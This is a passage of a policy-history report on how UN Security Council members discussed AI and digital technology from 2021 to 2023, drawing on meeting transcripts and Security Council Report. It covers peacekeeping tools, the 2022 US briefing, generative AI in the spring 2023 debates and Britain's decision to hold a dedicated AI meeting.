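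The Irish speech closely resembles Roberts's May article in several places. Both describe the potential to offer UN peacekeepers "greater situational awareness and improved data analysis", then discuss the growing importance of these technologies and their risks to peace. Ireland may have borrowed from the article, or both may have used an earlier text. Roberts was writing there about AI and drones, while the Irish ambassador spoke of "technology", so the speech would be hard to find in a search for AI.

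Guterres told the Council that "we are also seeing the increased use of autonomous weapons systems" and called for enough human control over the use of force. He spoke five months after the report on the Kargu-2 drone in Libya but did not mention it. No Council member responded to his remarks on autonomous weapons.

### The statement, and why members could agree on it

India had circulated a first draft of the presidential statement at the end of July. According to Security Council Report's *Peacekeeping* (2021), members went through two rounds of comments and one round of negotiation, which was apparently not contentious. India then put the text "under silence", meaning it would pass unless a member objected by a deadline. Members objected twice. One wanted a reference to gender, which India added. Another wanted to limit the text to the safety of peacekeepers, but the compromise also covered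 the protection of civilians.

The UN Security Council's draft statement under silence procedure does not mention AI, machine learning, algorithms or autonomous weapons. It already has the wording on gender and on civilians, so later changes are unlikely to have added AI. Hansen and Miyashita's *Supporting the implementation of mandated tasks through digital technologies* quotes extracts from the adopted statement, and these also match the draft. The draft comes closest to AI in a passage on "improved collection, analysis and dissemination of data", which could cover the tools in Mali and Congo but does not name them.

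Umayam and Niederberger attribute the contrast with the May meeting to the difference in subject. China had asked about technologies in general, which invited states to discuss any possible use of them, while India asked what peacekeepers needed. They conclude that debates about specific needs may be more coherent and less contentious than debates about general capabilities, but may also avoid the most pressing issues.

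The two meetings also differed in ways that weaken the comparison. India needed an agreed text and spent weeks negotiating one, while China's meeting could not have adopted a text. Jaishankar had the Council adopt the statement before the first speech, so the calm debate cannot have produced it. The United States and Britain were also less inclined to criticise India than China over surveillance. Russia's behaviour supports the explanation, however, because it stayed away in May but attended in August and praised the results as "genuinely balanced documents".

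The same Council members could agree on technology for peacekeepers while they were arguing about technology in general. In May 2021, the month of the Arria-formula meeting and also under China's presidency, the Council adopted another presidential statement on peacekeeping. In it, the Council encouraged "field-focused, reliable and cost-effective new technologies" that met the practical needs of the people using them (UN Security Council, 2021). India's statement repeated most of this wording and added "gender responsive", so it partly extended an existing agreement.

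Members still disagreed in August. Some had long worried that drones flown by UN missions could intrude on a state's sovereignty. In its concept note, India tried to reassure them that technology must not be a euphemism for "non-transparent or intrusive technology" used for political ends. But China wanted missions to consult host countries before using surveillance equipment, and Russia said that digital tools must not undermine the sovereignty of the host state or its neighbours. Russia, Niger and Norway raised the issue of local people's privacy or personal data.

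Guterres spoke about autonomous weapons and cyberattacks, and Kenya about terrorists, so Umayam and Niederberger slightly overstate when they write that nobody strayed into other uses of technology. But no state accused another. The draft statement called for better "surveillance and monitoring capacities" for missions, three months after surveillance had been the main complaint at China's meeting, though this time the UN would be doing the monitoring. The draft required missions to follow international law and UN guidelines and called for consultation with host countries, but it did not mention privacy.

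### Evidence of crimes and hate speech

Two other Arria-formula meetings in 2021 dealt with particular uses of technology. On 12 May, five days before China's meeting, members discussed how technology could help bring Islamic State fighters to justice. Umayam and Niederberger list Iraq, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the United States as the initiators. UNITAD, the UN team investigating the group's crimes in Iraq, described the tools it used to collect evidence.

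Kelly told the 17 May meeting that members had heard the previous week how UNITAD used "innovative technologies, including artificial intelligence, to gather and analyse evidence of mass killings". The Emirates, India and the United Kingdom also spoke approvingly of UNITAD's work on 17 May but did not link it to AI. None of these states opposed the purpose for which the investigators were using the technology, much as in the peacekeeping debate.

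In October 2021, Kenya held a meeting on hate speech and social media. At the August debate, its ambassador had asked for missions to be able to detect inflammatory posts that endangered civilians and peacekeepers, and said that governments should push social media companies to respond. Kenya invited Facebook, Twitter and TikTok to the October meeting, along with the UN's adviser on preventing genocide and the digital rights group Access Now. The meeting was closed, and there is no public record of whether anyone raised the companies' algorithms, which decide what users see and help to find hate speech.

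## Who raised AI at the May 2022 technology briefing, and what led to a dedicated meeting?

Six of the fifteen Council members and two of the three invited speakers mentioned AI at the American briefing on technology and security of 23 May 2022. None made it their main subject, and members argued mostly about the war in Ukraine, internet shutdowns and trade in technology. ChatGPT came out that November, and by May 2023 it had come up in a Council debate on a quite different subject. By late June Britain had decided to hold a Council meeting devoted to AI, apparently as part of the same campaign as the AI safety summit it planned to host.

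### The American briefing

The United States held the Council presidency in May 2022 and chose digital technologies as the subject of the briefing. Its ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, told reporters it was "long past time" for the Council to deal with their effect on peace and security. In its concept note, the United States said it wanted members to understand how these technologies were shaping conflicts and how the UN had to adapt. Security Council Report's *Technology and Security* (2022), which previewed what the invited speakers and several members were likely to raise, did not mention AI.

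The official transcript, UN Security Council's *9039th meeting* (2022), contains "artificial intelligence" fifteen times, compared with four in India's debate on peacekeeping the previous August. The May briefing's broader subject probably explains some of the increase, and China and the United Arab Emirates account for more than half of the uses, with four each. Still, two permanent members, China and the United Kingdom, mentioned AI in May, whereas none had in August. The table covers all eighteen speakers.

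| Speaker | Named AI? | What they said about AI, or closest to it |
|---|---|---|
| Rosemary DiCarlo, UN political affairs chief | Yes | Online dialogues in peace talks; discriminatory systems |
| Nanjala Nyabola, digital rights researcher | Yes | Injustice built into AI |
| Dirk Druet, McGill University | No | Language processing in UN missions |
| Albania | Yes | Benefits in farming and medicine; surveillance |
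| China | Yes | Benefits; its position paper on military AI |
| India | Yes | Misuse by terrorists |
| Kenya | Yes | Misuse that threatens national stability |
| United Arab Emirates | Yes | Drones, extremist content, humanitarian aid |
| United Kingdom | Yes | Models to help prevent conflict |
| Gabon | No | "Robotization" of societies |
| Brazil, France, Ghana, Ireland, Mexico, Norway, Russia, United States | No | Other digital technology |

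The most concrete examples came from the UN's own work. DiCarlo said the UN had used "artificial intelligence-assisted digital dialogues" to hear from thousands of people during peace negotiations, including women and others usually excluded from such talks. In Libya, the UN mission had held five digital dialogues with more than 1,000 participants each. She said the dialogues had made the peace process more legitimate, because communities could see that somebody was listening. She did not explain what the AI did, though one obvious use would be sorting thousands of written answers into groups.

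Druet, who had helped develop the UN's technology for several years, said the missions in Somalia and Mali used natural language processing, software that analyses speech or text, to follow local opinion and national politics. He also said Facebook's algorithms had promoted extreme ideas in Myanmar and so contributed to the genocidal violence against the Rohingya. Both technologies are AI by most definitions, but a search for the term would miss his speech.

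He was also more critical of the UN than other speakers. He said missions might be tempted to copy the way national armies use sensitive technology, although missions have different interests and responsibilities and depend on local people believing they are impartial. He wanted the UN to develop its own tools and rules and to admit how little it could do to protect personal information from governments and armed groups that wanted it.

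The British delegate, James Roscoe, said his country was working with others and with industry on AI models for conflict prevention, so that governments could act before a crisis. The United Arab Emirates said AI and predictive analytics could help aid agencies prepare for emergencies. Ireland had mentioned AI at both of the 2021 meetings but did not this time, although its delegate reused a phrase about peacekeepers from the August speech.

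### Terrorists, surveillance and China's paper

India said terrorist misuse of AI and 3D printing needed the Council's immediate attention. It gave no example, and spoke for much longer about cryptocurrencies, prepaid cards and recruitment in gaming chat rooms. India also repeated its warning from the previous May that machine learning and big data could make attacks more lethal. This time it gave the warning while describing states that used digital tools for "cross-border terrorism" and to attack hospitals and energy supplies.

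Kenya's delegate named AI only when listing it with big data and social media as things whose misuse the UN should help countries manage. The delegate also discussed terrorists' use of "data-driven" technology, but did not repeat Kenya's August 2021 claim that terrorists were already using AI.

The United Arab Emirates made several points about AI. Its ambassador, Lana Nusseibeh, said technology companies had invested in AI tools and human moderators to remove extremist content, but terrorists were still recruiting online. Her view was less hopeful than the one the UN's counter-terrorism chief had expressed in 2019.

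Albania and DiCarlo were more worried about governments. Albania said AI was "doing wonders" in farming and medicine but could lead to undue surveillance of particular communities. DiCarlo said that some AI systems might discriminate. Nyabola, who ran the Advox digital rights project, mentioned the injustices "embedded within artificial intelligence" only briefly, at the end of a passage on democracies that exported surveillance technology to authoritarian states. She spoke mostly about the internet, and asked the Council not to treat the meeting as an invitation to militarise it.

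China was the only member to mention a proposal on military AI. Its ambassador, Zhang Jun, said that at the end of 2021 China had put forward a position paper on regulating military applications of AI, based on years of discussion at the UN. He called it a "viable framework" for exploring what these applications meant for strategic security, rules and ethics. He did not say what rules the paper proposed or ask the Council to do anything with it. He mentioned it alongside a Chinese data security initiative and a set of biosecurity guidelines, as evidence that China managed the risks of technology responsibly. He had just complained at length about other governments' restrictions on technology companies, so he was probably defending China's reputation as much as promoting the paper.

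### Did anyone worry about losing control of AI?

AI came up at the May 2022 briefing only in connection with weapons and drones. DiCarlo repeated Secretary-General António Guterres's position that machines able to kill without human involvement are "politically unacceptable, morally repugnant" and that international law should prohibit them. No member supported or opposed her, and none mentioned autonomous weapons by name. Council members had also ignored similar remarks by Guterres in August 2021.

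Nusseibeh came closest when she said that commercial drones could use AI and other tools "to operate without manual control". Terrorists, she said, might soon send swarms of drones across borders that use AI and facial recognition to find targets. She said nobody would be able to tell which state or group had sent them, and asked how governments would respond lawfully to such an attack.

She worried that attackers would escape responsibility, not that the drones would stop obeying them. In the one attack she described in detail, the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen, tried to blow up an oil tanker in March 2020 with a boat full of explosives. Somebody was steering the boat remotely, so the attack did not involve autonomy. Roscoe replied that it would be progress if such drones could help peacekeepers "instead of attack people".

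Gabon's speech is harder to classify. According to the UN Security Council transcript, its ambassador, Michel Biang, said the world was at a tipping point towards "the robotization and digitization of our societies", of governance and of people's rights and obligations. The UN press summary, *Political Affairs Chief Spells Out Double-edged Nature of Digital Technologies*, reports that he was concerned about the robotization and digitization of battlefields. He spoke in French, and the transcript is the better evidence because it uses the official translation. It records a broader and vaguer warning than one about military robots. Biang also said that increasingly sophisticated weapons needed strict legal and ethical limits, and the summary's writer may have combined the two points.

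Other speakers said that technology was moving too fast. Albania's ambassador thought it usually developed before states could grasp its full impact, and Nyabola said that "our appetite for digitalization is outpacing our awareness of its implications". Both were describing laws and public understanding that lagged behind, not an AI system that its makers cannot control.

### What members argued about instead

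Russia had invaded Ukraine three months earlier. Albania and France accused Russia of attacking a satellite network an hour before the invasion, and the United States accused it of censoring the internet and arresting journalists. The Russian ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, answered with the longest speech by any member and did not mention AI.

Nebenzia accused Western governments of "cyber-totalitarianism", blamed Ukraine for civilian deaths in the town of Bucha, and said that Ukraine claimed to have more than 300,000 people in a cyberarmy that nobody would be able to control. Roscoe replied that satellite images had shown bodies in Bucha's streets while Russian forces still occupied the town. Thomas-Greenfield spoke again at the end of the meeting to say that Russia had just spread the kind of disinformation that members had met to discuss.

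Internet shutdowns caused less argument, partly because the governments that speakers criticised most were not present. Nyabola cited the digital rights group Access Now, which counted 182 shutdowns in 34 countries in 2021, up from 159 in 29 countries the year before. The United States and France criticised the shutdown in northern Ethiopia, and several members criticised Myanmar's.

On trade, Zhang repeated China's complaint from the previous May. He said that "certain Governments" had stretched the idea of national security to suppress other countries' technology companies, and had formed exclusive clubs to protect their own monopolies. He didn't name the United States but plainly meant it. Thomas-Greenfield defended American export controls on companies that develop, trade or use spyware.

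Members also disagreed about whether the Council should be discussing these issues. Norway said the subject was "at the core of the mandate" of the Council, and Albania wanted the Council to lead in assessing the risks. The United Arab Emirates thought the Council should address technology as a subject in its own right and move "beyond admiring the problem". Nebenzia repeated Russia's view that information security belonged in the General Assembly, and said the briefing did not replace the Assembly's Open-Ended Working Group.

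Russia could fairly claim an interest in that forum, since it had first raised the subject at the UN in 1998. But Security Council Report noted that the group had failed to adopt its programme of work that year because states could not agree on how companies and civil society should take part, so sending the discussion there would have delayed it. China did not support Russia on this point. Zhang praised the Assembly's work but also welcomed the chance to continue the discussion in the Council.

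None of these disputes was about AI. Members accused each other of things that governments and hackers were already doing, mostly without AI. China and Britain agreed on little else that day, but both could speak well of AI because neither was accusing the other of misusing it.

### AI in the debates of spring 2023

In spring 2023, the Security Council's monthly presidents chose broad subjects for their main debates. Russia held one on multilateralism and the UN Charter on 24 April (UN Security Council's *Maintenance of international peace and security* (2023)), Switzerland held one on trust and lasting peace on 3 May, and the United Arab Emirates held one on "human fraternity" on 14 June.

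At least three speakers mentioned AI at the Swiss debate, according to the UN Security Council's *9315th meeting* (2023). 'Funmi Olonisakin, a professor of security at King's College London whom Switzerland had invited to brief the Council, said that progress in AI was making systems more capable, but that there was "less advancement in humans' ability to control them". She was expressing a general worry about control, not limited to weapons, that nobody had raised in May 2022.

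Olonisakin used AI to illustrate a larger argument that science was changing faster than institutions could anticipate its effects on war and peace, and that institutions should start by studying the people who will govern in 2050. She did not go into how control might fail. Later in the speech she said institutions should encourage investment to make technology, including AI, "safer and peace-leaning".

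The Emirati delegate was the first member to speak after the Swiss president. The transcript gives only the surname Al Olama, presumably Omar Al Olama, the country's minister of state for AI. He told the Council that his speech "was written by a human", but that an AI agent such as ChatGPT might soon write such speeches. He thought such tools could strengthen peacekeeping or harm it, and that "bad actors" could use them to manipulate public opinion. He wanted the UN to work with companies and others to benefit from the technology.

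So generative AI, which produces text, images or sound on request, had come up in the Council by 3 May. Malta's ambassador, Vanessa Frazier, may also have been referring to it when she said people needed better media and digital literacy to judge what was true "in the burgeoning age of artificial intelligence".

In the same debate, Brazil's ambassador said that expanding the Council's tasks into areas that other forums were already considering did nothing for trust or credibility. The remark did not mention technology, but it was relevant to any future AI meeting and showed that Russia was not alone in this view.

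No speaker mentioned AI on 14 June, not even the Emirates, whose delegate had spoken about ChatGPT six weeks earlier. The transcript of the Emirates' debate, UN Security Council's *9346th meeting* (2023), has many references to hate speech and false information online, but speakers blamed social media, "modern technologies" or "advanced technology". Guterres told members that social media had given people who spread hatred "a global bullhorn for bile", and cited a survey in which 75 per cent of UN peacekeepers saw false information as a direct threat to their safety.

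Guterres probably left it out deliberately. Two days before the debate, he launched a policy brief on false information and hate speech online. In a post that day, quoted in the United Nations' *UN chief calls for new era of social media integrity* (2023), he wrote that alarm over generative AI, "as relevant as it is", must not obscure the damage digital technology was already doing.

### Why Britain chose AI

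Britain was due to hold the Council presidency in July 2023. In March its Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had published a white paper on regulating AI, and on 7 June Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that Britain would host the first major summit on AI safety later in the year. The government wanted participants to discuss AI's risks and how countries could work together to reduce them. In its forecast of 2 July, Security Council Report wrote that the Council's meeting on AI appeared to be part of this British campaign.

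The timing supports that reading. Britain had last held the presidency in April 2022, when it focused on sexual violence in conflict and Covid-19 in war zones. If it had not used July 2023 for AI, its next chance as president would have come long after the summit.

British diplomats gave a more general explanation. James Kariuki, the deputy ambassador, said in an interview on 27 June that Britain wanted to use its presidency to "rally international cooperation around future technologies", as well as to defend the UN Charter over Ukraine. He said the AI meeting would be "a serious discussion on the opportunities and risks". On 3 July the ambassador, Barbara Woodward, told reporters that AI could help track data on humanitarian aid, and she mentioned the unregulated use of nuclear weapons among the security risks.

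Both accounts come from PassBlue's *The UK Is Angling for Global Oversight of AI Through the UN* (2023), but the title goes further than the diplomats did. Kariuki spoke of cooperation to promote safe and responsible use, and did not call for a global regulator. At home, Britain planned to have each industry apply existing rules, guided by five principles, including safety, transparency and fairness. The proposal for a UN watchdog for AI came from Guterres, who was due to speak at the meeting. Security Council Report did not expect the Council to adopt anything, so members who preferred another forum had less to object to.

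Roscoe, speaking for Britain in May 2022, had mentioned AI in a single sentence, as a tool that could help prevent conflict. Britain was now presenting AI itself as something that could help or harm international security.

Security Council Report's own previews changed in a similar way. Before the American briefing in 2022, it wrote that "digital technologies" were playing an increasingly critical role in the UN's work, and listed early warning, humanitarian coordination, the protection of civilians and mediation. In July 2023 it wrote the same of "AI technologies and tools", with the same list in almost the same words. The UN had certainly adopted more AI in those fourteen months, but AI had not replaced its satellite maps and online consultations, so part of the apparent growth of AI as a Council subject was a change of label.

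Security Council Report now warned that people could use AI to improve cyberattacks and perhaps to design biological weapons. Nobody at the 2022 briefing had connected AI with biological weapons, though Zhang had discussed both in the same speech.

Britain scheduled the meeting for 18 July, with its foreign secretary, James Cleverly, as chair. At the start of July it expected two outside experts, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Kai-Fu Lee, co-founder of the investment firm Sinovation Ventures. The invitations went instead to Jack Clark, co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (UN Security Council). Each pair combined someone from a leading Western AI company with a prominent figure in Chinese AI, probably to keep China interested. Britain sent its concept note to the Secretary-General on 14 July.
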